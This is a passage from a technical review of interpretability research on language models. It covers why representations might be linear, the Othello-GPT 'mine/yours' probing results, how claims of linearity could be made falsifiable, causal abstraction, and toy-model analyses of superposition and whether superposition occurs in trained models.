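*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) argues that the softmax, which turns a model's scores for words into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss, which training minimises, together favour linear representations. Lee and colleagues stress that their proof covers only the last layer.

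A simplified argument shows why this is plausible. Suppose that changing a text from being about a man to being about a woman always alters the log-odds between any two next words by the same amount, whatever else the text contains. Let λ₀ and λ₁ be the final vectors before and after the change. A model that predicts perfectly must satisfy

(λ₁ − λ₀)·(γ(a) − γ(b)) = the fixed amount for the words a and b,

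for every pair of words. If the differences between word vectors span the whole space, these equations have only one solution. The difference λ₁ − λ₀ must then be the same vector in every text, which makes it a direction for gender. Real language satisfies the assumption at best approximately, since the gender of a character affects the next word much more in some sentences than in others.

A second explanation concerns the training data. Earlier work had found that a linear map could turn a model's vector for a country into the vector for its capital, but that this failed for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both kinds of fact. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), as Lee and colleagues report, fitted maps of the form

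h_object ≈ W·h_subject + b

in GPT-J and OLMo 7B. The maps tended to work for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data, and to fail for rare combinations. This helps explain why some relations are linear and others are not, which the argument from the softmax does not. So far, however, it is only a correlation. A map from one thing to another is also a looser kind of linearity than a shared direction, because W can treat every country differently, whereas a direction adds the same vector to all of them.

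Training data may account for circles as well. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Prieto and others showing that correlations in the data can produce cyclical arrangements of features. If that is why the weekdays form a circle, the shape reflects how people write about them, and the model may not use it in any calculation.

Later layers can also use directions with little computation, since a neuron or attention head can read one with a single dot product. This applies to every layer but does not rule out other codes, since a network can take several steps to decode them.

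### Proofs for the last layer, evidence from the middle

The mathematical results of Park, Jiang and their colleagues all depend on the formula that turns the final vector into word probabilities. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers, but Lee and colleagues found that experiments usually give the clearest linear results in those layers. Probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. Information about places and dates is about as readable by the middle of the network as it ever gets. For truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and several other properties, the best layer in a 28-layer model was the 15th. The non-linear representations in Lee and colleagues' survey came most often from the last layer.

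Lee and colleagues use simple algebra to connect measurement and intervention at any layer. If a probe reads a feature as v·h, adding αv to the activation h raises the reading by α‖v‖². This guarantees only that the probe's reading changes. The unembedding matrix determines how the output responds to a change at the last layer, but the response to a change at a middle layer depends on all the remaining layers. Only an experiment can show whether those layers use the direction v.

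Part of the discrepancy may arise because the last layer's vector only has to predict the next word, so it can drop information about the text that does not affect that prediction. That could explain why probes for general properties do worse there, but not why the middle layers should be linear. Lee and colleagues list this as an open problem. Until someone solves it, the proofs do not directly support the many studies that look for directions in the middle layers.

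## What would refute the linear representation hypothesis

The small GRUs refute the claim that all neural networks represent every feature as a direction. Most papers that invoke the linear representation hypothesis assume a weaker claim, and it is harder to say what evidence would count against it. A network trained on the board game Othello is a good test case because it first looked like a counterexample and later became some of the best-known evidence for the hypothesis.

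### One board, two sets of labels

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from only the sequence of squares played so far. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal in 0.01 percent of cases.

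To find out whether the network keeps track of the board, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4 percent, not much better than the 26.7 percent on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 percent. The researchers also altered the activations by gradient descent until this probe output a different board, and the network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The network seemed to represent the board non-linearly and to use that representation.

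Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled discs as belonging to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours") instead of as black or white. Linear probes for black and white reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy, depending on the layer. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" started at 91 percent and reached 99 percent by layer 4.

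The two results are compatible. Let t be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Let m be 1 for a disc of the current player and −1 for an opponent's disc. The disc's colour is the product t·m, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. If the network stores t and m along two directions, a linear probe can read either one but not their product. The two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), lie at opposite corners of a square and the two white cases at the other corners, so no straight line separates black from white. A probe with a hidden layer can separate them, and Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspects that the probe of Li and colleagues did this.

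### A confirmed prediction or a redefined feature

Nanda considers the result a success for the hypothesis. He had expected to find simpler linear features underneath, though he took the successful interventions as moderate evidence for a non-linear code. He also reports, second-hand, that Chris Olah had predicted a linear representation in advance, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original study, expected a non-linear one. Informed people therefore disagreed about the outcome, as they should if a prediction is risky. Nanda found his labels by generalising from a neuron that responded to white on square D1 and black on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse on even moves, rather than by trying one label after another until a probe worked.

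A sceptic can reply that proponents changed the feature after the first one failed the test. Li and colleagues asked whether the network represents black and white linearly, and it does not. The prediction of an underlying linear representation is also almost impossible to refute. A probe with a hidden layer first computes weighted sums of the activations, so anything it finds depends on linear functions of them. If nobody had thought of "mine" and "yours", proponents could have kept looking for a linear representation.

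Nanda and colleagues concede part of this with the example of a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity that appears in Newton's law. They admit that which of the two is the natural feature may depend on the observer.

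The interventions are the best answer to the sceptic. Changing the labels can make a probe succeed, but it does not guarantee that adding the probe's direction to the activations will change the network's moves. Nanda and colleagues tried this in 1,000 positions, changing the owner of one disc each time. Judging by the altered board, they counted as errors any legal moves missing from the network's top predictions and any illegal moves among them. The average was 2.72 errors without an intervention, 0.12 with the gradient method of Li and colleagues, and 0.10 with the addition of a vector. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same probe accuracies for "mine" and "yours", and reports that a linear probe works even on a one-layer version of the network.

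Othello-GPT very likely represents "mine" and "yours" linearly. It is less clear whether the general hypothesis passed a test, because there is no record of anyone saying beforehand what would count as failure. The researchers could have listed ten labels in advance, each combining a disc's colour with one other fact about the game. A label would have passed if linear probes for it reached 95 percent accuracy by a given layer and adding the probes' directions steered the moves as well as gradient descent does. If all ten labels had failed, the network would have been a counterexample. The limit on the number of labels matters most, because an unlimited search would probably find something linear in any network.

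### Why counterexamples miss the weak version

Lee and colleagues argue that this problem affects the whole literature. Most papers rely on the weak version, that networks represent some features as directions. Whenever someone finds a non-linearly represented feature, a defender can answer, "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" Lee and colleagues therefore consider this modest-sounding version the hardest to handle.

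Supporting examples also do little to settle whether the hypothesis is true. Finding a direction for the gender of nouns does not imply that there is one for gender bias in sentences about nurses, even if both features are called "gender". Evidence is also harder to accumulate than in physics, because language models become outdated and their successors have new activation spaces. Statistical tests can reject the assumption that a network's vectors are unrelated to attributes such as age or occupation, but the structure they detect may not be the structure that the hypothesis describes.

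Taken literally, the weak version is already settled rather than unfalsifiable. It claims only that some features are linear, which one good example is enough to prove, and there are many. It leaves open whether the next feature will be linear. Yet many papers cite the hypothesis to justify using linear probes, sparse autoencoders or steering vectors on new features, which would require a reason to expect those features to be linear.

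### A definition that can fail

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose that every claim should name a model M, a location l inside it, a feature f and a distribution D of inputs. The feature comes with a correct value y(x) for each input x, a loss that measures errors, and a tolerance ε. If h(x) is the activation at l, the model represents the feature linearly when there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

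E[loss(W·h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over inputs drawn from D. In other words, some linear probe stays within the tolerated error. Lee and colleagues call this the formation of a representation. Its use is a separate claim, which requires that a specified intervention on h(x) change the output as a real change in the feature would.

For example, let M be Othello-GPT, l the residual stream at layer 4, and D the random legal games. Let f be the state of a square (mine, yours or empty). Let the error be the fraction of squares the probe classifies wrongly, and let ε be 0.05. The linear probe's error is about 0.01, so the network represents this feature linearly. If the states are instead black, white and empty, the error is 0.25, so the claim fails. These are separate claims under the definition, so the second fails even though the first holds.

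The choice of ε matters. With a tolerance of 0.3, black and white would pass too, even though guessing the most likely state for each square and move gets 62 percent of squares right. A failed probe is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because the definition requires only that some W and b work, and training might not find them.

It is harder to judge whether the network uses the representation. Nanda and colleagues added their vectors at every layer, and the moves changed only if they intervened on enough layers. The drop from 2.72 errors to 0.10 therefore shows that the network uses these directions somewhere, but not that it uses them at layer 4. Nanda's earlier experiments succeeded with an intervention after layer 4 alone, but he looked only at individual cases. The definition also sets a tolerance only for whether the representation forms, so one still has to decide how many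 errors are too many when testing whether the network uses it.

The choice of game positions also matters. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computes all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, which suggests that it uses a shortcut. Intervening on the board representation in these later positions still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using the board.

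A third feature, which discs the latest move flipped, shows why whether a model forms a linear representation and whether it uses it need separate tests. Linear probes detect these discs with a score of up to 97 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false detections, but intervening on this direction only reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, a weaker effect than for "mine" and "yours".

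Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw the same distinction between decoding a concept and intervening on it to change the output. They want researchers to specify the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the explanations that fit their evidence equally well.

### What the repair gives up

Under this definition, researchers can refute individual claims, but no general claim remains for them to test. The error of 0.25 for black and white at layer 4 implies nothing about other layers or networks. The linear representation hypothesis becomes a template with four blanks, and researchers would have to fill it in and test the resulting claim for each new case.

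In the Othello case, Nanda looked for a simpler feature because he expected that where a linear probe fails and a non-linear one succeeds, there is probably a linear feature underneath. Neither specific version of the hypothesis, for colour or for ownership, contains that general expectation. It was useful as a heuristic, and a list of separate results could not have replaced it.

People can still generalise under this definition, but they have to say which models, locations, features and inputs they are generalising about. They could claim, for instance, that a certain kind of model represents at least 90 percent of features linearly. That claim could be refuted, but testing it requires a population of features to sample from. The 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested are not a sample of this kind, since most came from an existing collection of word relations. Sampling the latents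 of a sparse autoencoder would be circular, since each latent has a direction by construction. The percentage would also depend on whether one counts the weekdays as one feature or seven.

A claim about when linear representations arise can be tested without surveying all of a model's representations. One such claim is that linear maps between subjects and objects tend to emerge for pairs that often occur together in the training data. Lee and colleagues single this work out because it asks when linear representations arise instead of adding another example. To test the claim, one could count the pairs in a new model's training data, predict which relations will be linear, and only then fit the maps. It would count against the claim if a relation whose pairs often occur together had no linear map, or if one whose pairs rarely do had a good one. The GRU results suggest that the width of the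 network's vector is another condition.

Claims of this kind are the better compromise, because they can be refuted and also apply to cases nobody has examined. Few such claims exist so far.

### Why a match needs a restricted map

Linearity has a second role that does not depend on whether the hypothesis is true. To show that a network implements a particular algorithm, researchers can use causal abstraction. They match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activations and check whether intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the matching part.

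Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested this on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, and it outputs the other name. To look for this variable in a network, one

1. converts a layer's activations into new coordinates with a reversible map,
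2. replaces some of these coordinates with their values from another sentence,
3. converts the result back and lets the network finish, and
4. checks whether the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Researchers train the map to make as many of these answers agree as possible. They usually allow only linear maps, in effect rotations, so they assume that the variable occupies a linear subspace.

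Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction a perfect match always exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
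- The network solves the task.

The proof uses a map that can do the algorithm's computation itself. Because each activation identifies its input, the map can look up the input, compute the algorithm's variable, and write it into one coordinate. After a swap, it can send the new combination to whatever activation makes the network output the right answer. The match is therefore no evidence of how the network itself computes.

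In practice, the match also appeared in networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and, using non-linear maps, got perfect agreement on models with random weights. In the largest model, the most complex map agreed with the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect agreement only when the model was fully trained, and their success rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

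One objection is that the perfect map is an extreme case of overfitting. Sutter and colleagues partly agree. Agreement was low when they tested the maps on names absent from training, so one could require a map to generalise to new names before taking it seriously. But the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so success on unseen data is not enough unless those data differ from the training data in the right way.

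The theorem's assumptions are also open to challenge. Sutter and colleagues proved that different inputs almost surely give different activations in transformers with random weights, but the proof ignores the limited precision of computers. The third assumption can fail when a model's last layer is too narrow to make every word the most likely one. These exceptions limit the theorem, but they do not account for the results of the experiments with random weights.

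A third response is to prefer the simplest map that achieves a good match. Researchers had the same debate about complex probes and never agreed on how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Allowing only linear maps avoids that problem. But linear maps sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the model solved the task, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

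The linearity requirement is thus partly a methodological rule. It makes a match informative, because a linear map can easily fail to produce one. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to count the closer agreement between linear maps and training progress as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, but they could not justify this formally.

A match can be informative with any family of maps, linear or not, provided researchers choose the family beforehand and it is too limited to carry out the algorithm on its own. The interventions that worked on the smallest GRUs relied on scale instead of subspaces, but they followed a fixed formula and could have failed.

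## Superposition in a toy model

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active. In a very small network, one can calculate whether the extra features are worth this interference. The answer depends largely on how often features are active together.

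### Nearly perpendicular directions

In a space with m dimensions, at most m directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. Choosing directions at random is enough to prove this. The cosine of the angle between two random directions exceeds a tolerance ε in absolute value with probability at most 2·exp(−mε²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so if N is below exp(mε²/4), the expected number of pairs that exceed the tolerance is less than one, and some set of N directions must have no such pair. With 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees about 28,000 directions for a tolerance of 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for a tolerance of 0.2.

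A network may be unable to read its features even when each has a separate direction, because small overlaps add up. If 100 other features are active and each overlaps with the target by 0.1, their combined interference can be ten times as large as the signal. Shi and colleagues give a simpler example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. These directions are as far apart as possible, but they sum to zero, so three equally active features look the same as no active features.

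### Sparse signals from few measurements

One can recover a long list of numbers from a few sums if nearly all the numbers are zero. Suppose that only one of 1,000 numbers x₁, x₂, … is nonzero. The sum of the numbers and the sum of each number multiplied by its position are enough to find it. If these sums are 5 and 3,200, the nonzero number is 5 and its position is 3,200/5 = 640. The method fails with two nonzero numbers, since x₁ = x₃ = 1 gives the same sums as x₂ = 2.

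Compressed sensing generalises this idea. If at most k of n numbers are nonzero, roughly k·log(n/k) suitable sums are enough to recover them using an optimisation procedure that favours sparse answers. Shi and colleagues report that a fixed linear readout, which has no such procedure, needs a number of sums nearly proportional to k² to work for every combination of active features.

A network layer can do more than a linear readout but much less than a general optimisation procedure. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the limits of compressed sensing as upper limits on superposition in their toy model. If each of n features is active with a fixed probability, the number active at once grows with n, so the number of recoverable features grows linearly, not exponentially, with the number of dimensions, m. More features can be recovered per dimension when the features are sparser.

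### The model

The toy model of 2022 compresses n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and tries to restore them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each entry of x is one feature. It is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the model uses the same matrix to store and read features. Training minimises the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

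If a single feature is active with value 1, the loss, summed over which feature it is, is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ·ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

The first sum is the loss from failing to represent features, and the second is the loss from interference. Negative interference adds no loss, because the ReLU sets the affected outputs to zero. A negative bias b can also remove small positive interference, but it shrinks the real signals. A linear version of the model can't remove interference in these ways, so it never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions. It keeps the m most important features, as principal component analysis would.

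Elhage and colleagues trained a two-dimensional ReLU version of the model on five features of different importance. When the features were always active, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

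### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features, x₁ and x₂, and one dimension. Each feature is independently active with probability p = 1 − S.

One option is to give the two features opposite directions, W = (1, −1), with no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is inactive, the outputs are 0.6 and 0, which is correct. If x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.2, the outputs are 0.4 and 0, so both are wrong by 0.2. Whenever both features are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers is 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average.

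The other option is to reserve the dimension for x₁ and always guess the mean of x₂, which is p/2. When x₂ is inactive, the squared error is p²/4. When it is active, the average squared error is 1/3 − p/2 + p²/4.

| Active features | Probability | Cost with opposite directions | Cost with a dedicated dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | p²/4 |
| Only x₁ | p(1 − p) | 0 | p²/4 |
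| Only x₂ | p(1 − p) | 0 | 1/3 − p/2 + p²/4 |
| Both | p² | 1/3 | 1/3 − p/2 + p²/4 |

Weighting each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of p²/3 for opposite directions and p/3 − p²/4 for the dedicated dimension. Opposite directions have the lower loss when p/3 < 1/3 − p/4, which means p < 4/7. At p = 0.1 the losses are 0.0033 and 0.0308, so the loss with superposition is about one ninth as large. Opposite directions produce errors only when both features are active, and as p falls, this becomes rare much faster than a single feature being active.

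Without the ReLU, this advantage disappears. As in the earlier probe example, a linear readout loses half the variance of each feature, which is the same total loss as dropping one feature entirely.

The threshold of 4/7 comes from comparing two particular sets of weights. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the model without biases and found another arrangement for features that are often active, in which both weights are about 1/√2. Each output is then the average of x₁ and x₂. The loss is again p/3 − p²/4, so the threshold stays the same. But training can adjust all the weights and biases, so the threshold for the best possible network may be somewhat different.

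### A phase change

The two loss curves cross at p = 4/7. The lower of the two losses is continuous there, but its slope drops from 8/21 just below the threshold to 1/21 just above it. The better weights jump from (1, −1) to (1, 0), with no intermediate values. Physicists call this a first-order phase change. It happens as a property of the data varies, whereas the phase change of induction heads happens during training.

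The threshold also depends on the features' relative importance. If x₁ has importance 1 and x₂ has importance I ≤ 1, the same calculation shows that superposition is better when p < 4I/(2 + 5I). A feature one-tenth as important as the other is therefore worth storing only if p is below 0.16. Elhage and colleagues varied the relative importance from 0.1 to 10 and trained ten models for each combination of importance and sparsity. As their calculations predicted, the models either ignored the extra feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the whole dimension, with mostly sharp boundaries between these outcomes.

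Several outside researchers replicated the basic results. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced the phase diagrams and noted that they look quite different with other activation functions. McGrath found that one of the transitions is continuous, which explains a blurred region in the diagram. The finding that superposition depends on sparsity is therefore more robust than the exact shape of the phase boundaries.

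### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more features and dimensions, the directions form regular shapes. To describe them, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature, roughly the share of a dimension that it gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)².

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1. For directions of length one, the common shapes give these values:

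| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Cosines with the other features | Dimensionality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 (three times) | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 (twice) | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 (twice), −0.81 (twice) | 2/5 |

In each shape, the dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Scherlis and others that the total can never be larger.

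When Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the dimensionalities clustered at these fractions instead of spreading evenly. Opposite pairs were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. The ReLU helps explain the shapes. In a pair, triangle or tetrahedron, all interference from a single active feature is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. A pentagon fits more features into the plane, but neighbouring directions interfere positively, which the model needs a negative bias to suppress.

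Larger shapes often split into smaller ones in perpendicular subspaces. Five points spread over an ordinary sphere, for example, form a triangle around the equator and a pair at the poles. The three features in the triangle do not interfere with the two at the poles. Each feature in the triangle has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each feature at the poles has 1/2, instead of all five having 3/5.

Making features unequal distorts the shapes and eventually replaces them with different ones. In a pentagon with p = 0.05, making one feature rarer let the others move towards it. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution left it out and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. Gradient descent often got stuck in the wrong shape, so the researchers had to train each model several times and keep the best result.

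In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry they found was "too elegant to be true" and partly peculiar to their model. A related model by Scherlis and others supports this. It uses a quadratic function in place of the ReLU and, according to Shi and colleagues, can favour one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU model forms small shapes.

Interference also made the toy models more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. An attacker can disturb the output for one feature by adding small amounts to the many features that overlap with it. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to apply this result to adversarial examples in practice, for which other explanations exist.

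### Computing with shared neurons

So far the network has only had to reproduce its input. A useful layer also computes new features, and storing features so that they overlap is not enough to make that possible.

Elhage and colleagues tested this with absolute values. A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could serve only 20 features without sharing. They trained 40 neurons on 100 features of decreasing importance, with values between −1 and 1. When at least 30 percent of the features were active at a time, each neuron served one feature. At 1 percent, the neurons for important features mostly served one feature each, while others served several. At 0.1 percent, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

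Some neurons handled two inputs with unequal weights. Suppose a neuron reads x₁ with weight 2 and x₂ with weight −½, and writes to the corresponding outputs with weights ½ and 2. If x₁ = 1, the neuron has the value 2 and correctly adds 1 to the output for x₁, but it also adds 4 to the output for x₂. If x₂ = −1, it adds 1 to the output for x₂ and only ¼ to the output for x₁. The interference therefore mostly affects the output for x₂. Another neuron strongly lowers that output when x₁ is positive, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero.

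The proofs about computation concern simpler on/off features. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that compute a list of r pairwise ANDs, each of which reports whether two particular inputs are both active. If few features are active at once, storing the r answers takes a number of dimensions proportional to log r. Computing them takes many more. The r pairs can appear in r! orders, and a design that can handle any order needs different weights for each, so the weights must hold at least log₂(r!) bits. For a million outputs this is about 18.5 million bits, so a single square matrix of 8-bit weights would have to be at least 1,500 neurons wide.

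In general, if the number of layers and the precision of the weights are fixed, the width must grow at least like √(r·log r). Adler and Shavit also constructed networks with about √r·log r neurons that compute every answer exactly when at most two inputs are active. Such a layer computes far more outputs than it has neurons, but the number of outputs grows roughly with the square of its width, while the number of features it can store grows exponentially.

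This lower bound applies to a design that must handle any of the lists, and a single fixed task can need a smaller network. Hänni and colleagues constructed a layer that computes the AND of every pair of n inputs. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of them are active. The average output of the neurons that read both members of a pair shows whether both are active. If each input has its own coordinate and the number of active inputs has a fixed limit, the required width grows no faster than log⁸ n. But Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ n is about 25 billion for a million inputs, so the theorem has little bearing on layers of realistic size.

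The proofs also don't imply that training will find these solutions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features, and it outperformed a network that handles 50 features perfectly and drops the rest. Bhagat and colleagues later found that the task also contained an unintended linear mixture of the features, and that the advantage disappeared without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the task without this mixture. With squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight, it spread each feature over five to seven neurons. Whether training produces computation in superposition therefore depends on the task and the loss as well as on sparsity.

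### Assumptions behind the result

Elhage and colleagues could call superposition the "ground truth" of their model because they had chosen the features. The columns of W are the feature directions by definition, and anyone can check how well the model reconstructs each feature. In a language model, researchers have to infer both the features and their directions, so they cannot simply count the features and compare that number with the number of dimensions.

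Sparsity is just as important, since p²/3 is small only if p is small. The distribution of the values also matters. In the quadratic model of Scherlis and others, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the kurtosis of a bell curve. Rare features with occasional large values easily meet this condition.

The toy model is trained to reconstruct its input, so restoring any feature lowers its loss. Because a language model is trained only to predict the next token, it can discard a feature that doesn't help, and it may use a feature in later layers without ever restoring its exact value. The toy model's importance weights stand in for usefulness, but the researchers set them by hand.

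Finally, the calculation assumes that features are active independently, so the probability that two are active together is p². Words and topics in real text clearly do not occur independently.

### Correlated features

In the two-feature example, correlation affects which arrangement has the lower loss. Let p be the probability that each feature is active, and q the probability that both are. Storing the features in opposite directions gives a loss of q/3, while storing them in the same direction, with weights of 1/√2, gives p/3 − q/4. Opposite directions are better when q/p, the probability that one feature is active given that the other is, is below 4/7. Above that, the same direction is better because each feature helps to predict the other.

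Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. Features that were never active together took opposite directions, while those that were always active together took perpendicular directions if there was room and otherwise lay side by side. With even less room, pairs of these features merged into a single direction for their sum.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied correlations from real text. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each feature was the presence of one word in a passage of 20 lines or paragraphs. They used the same ReLU autoencoder.

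In this setting, interference can be constructive. The word "December" raises the output for "Christmas", which is usually right because the two words tend to occur together. The effect is even clearer for "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members. The network barely reconstructed these words when they occurred alone, but it explained more than half of their variance in real passages. For "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the passages that contained it. The ReLU and a negative bias still suppressed false positives in similar passages without the word.

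This changes the geometry. Related words formed clusters and the months formed a circle in calendar order, instead of regular shapes that keep features apart. The clusters were distinct with 200 dimensions, weakened with 800, and returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The penalty favours overlap because filtering out interference requires a direction of length about one for each of the n features, so the squared weights sum to about n, while projecting correlated features onto their m main components requires a sum of only m.

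Prieto and colleagues call the arrangement linear superposition if a linear readout can recover the overlapping features. For the months, such a readout explained 98 percent of the variance. This use of "superposition" is broader than the usual one because it doesn't require more features than dimensions. The twelve months could have had perpendicular directions in the network's 1,000 dimensions, although the 10,000 words as a whole could not. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout explained at least half the variance for 522 of the most frequent words, while 4,073 words needed a non-linear readout, so filtering remained the more common mechanism.

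These experiments drop the assumption that features are independent, but the features are still known and the goal is still reconstruction. Training a network for a different goal can produce similar shapes for another reason. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another, using data with no correlations between the cities. It arranged the cities as a map, because subtracting coordinates solves the task. When the researchers removed everything except the two coordinate directions, accuracy fell only from 98 to 93 percent. To tell the two cases apart, they propose checking whether an arrangement matches the patterns in which features are active together. The circle of months matches these patterns, unlike the map.

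## Whether superposition occurs in trained language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so the usual evidence for superposition in these models is that many of their neurons are polysemantic. Several other explanations fit that observation.

### Other explanations for polysemantic neurons

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents feature f₁ along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and feature f₂ along (−1, 1)/√2. The neurons then have the values (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so both respond to both features. But the directions are perpendicular, so the features do not interfere, and rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. Such a rotation is quite plausible in the residual stream, because the architecture does not favour any particular coordinates there. It is less plausible for MLP neurons, because the function σ acts on each neuron separately,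 which favours aligning features with neurons.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and others found them in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random initial weights can place several features on the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there.

A neuron may also seem polysemantic because of the features the researcher chose. If a neuron fires for smooth, shiny surfaces, it responds to one property, but someone who sorts the images that activate it most into cars, apples and spoons will call it polysemantic. Researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and see a single meaning where there isn't one. Bolukbasi and others found confident descriptions for 80 percent of a model's coordinates, but also for 82 percent of random directions. The number of meanings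 a neuron seems to have is therefore a poor guide to what the network represents.

Bereska and Gavves treat rotation, redundancy caused by noise in training, and superposition as competing explanations, and adopt superposition as a working hypothesis. Shi and colleagues found no measurement of how much each contributes in a trained model.

### Counting the features

Knowing how many features a layer represents would help distinguish superposition from rival explanations. If a layer with m dimensions represents more than m features as directions, those directions cannot all be perpendicular, and rotating the coordinates will not make them so.

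To count features in a trained network, researchers would have to fix a layer, a list of features, a set of texts, a kind of decoder and a tolerated error. They would then have to show that a single decoder reads more than m of the features within that error, where m is the layer's number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the largest number of overlapping features that a decoder can read this way, divided by m. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a packing degree above 1 requires at least 769 features.

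The list of features must leave out any that follow from the others, because these could push the count above m without any superposition. For example, a decoder that can read "French" and "German" from two perpendicular directions can also read "French or German" by adding the two, if no text is in both languages. As with single probes, a low count is weaker evidence than a high one, because a better decoder might read more features.

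Shi and colleagues found no reported packing degree for any of the trained networks in their survey. The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary cannot replace this measure, because researchers choose that size. The paper on Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, warns that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

The most direct attempt in the survey to detect superposition in trained language models is a 2023 study by Gurnee and others. They trained probes for more than a hundred properties on Pythia models and restricted each probe to a few neurons. In early layers, they found neurons that could tell a compound word from other word pairs that shared one of its words, but that also responded to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the sum of three neurons' activations separated it almost perfectly from the other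 pairs. This is the pattern expected under superposition, where a group of neurons can identify a feature even though each neuron is ambiguous on its own.

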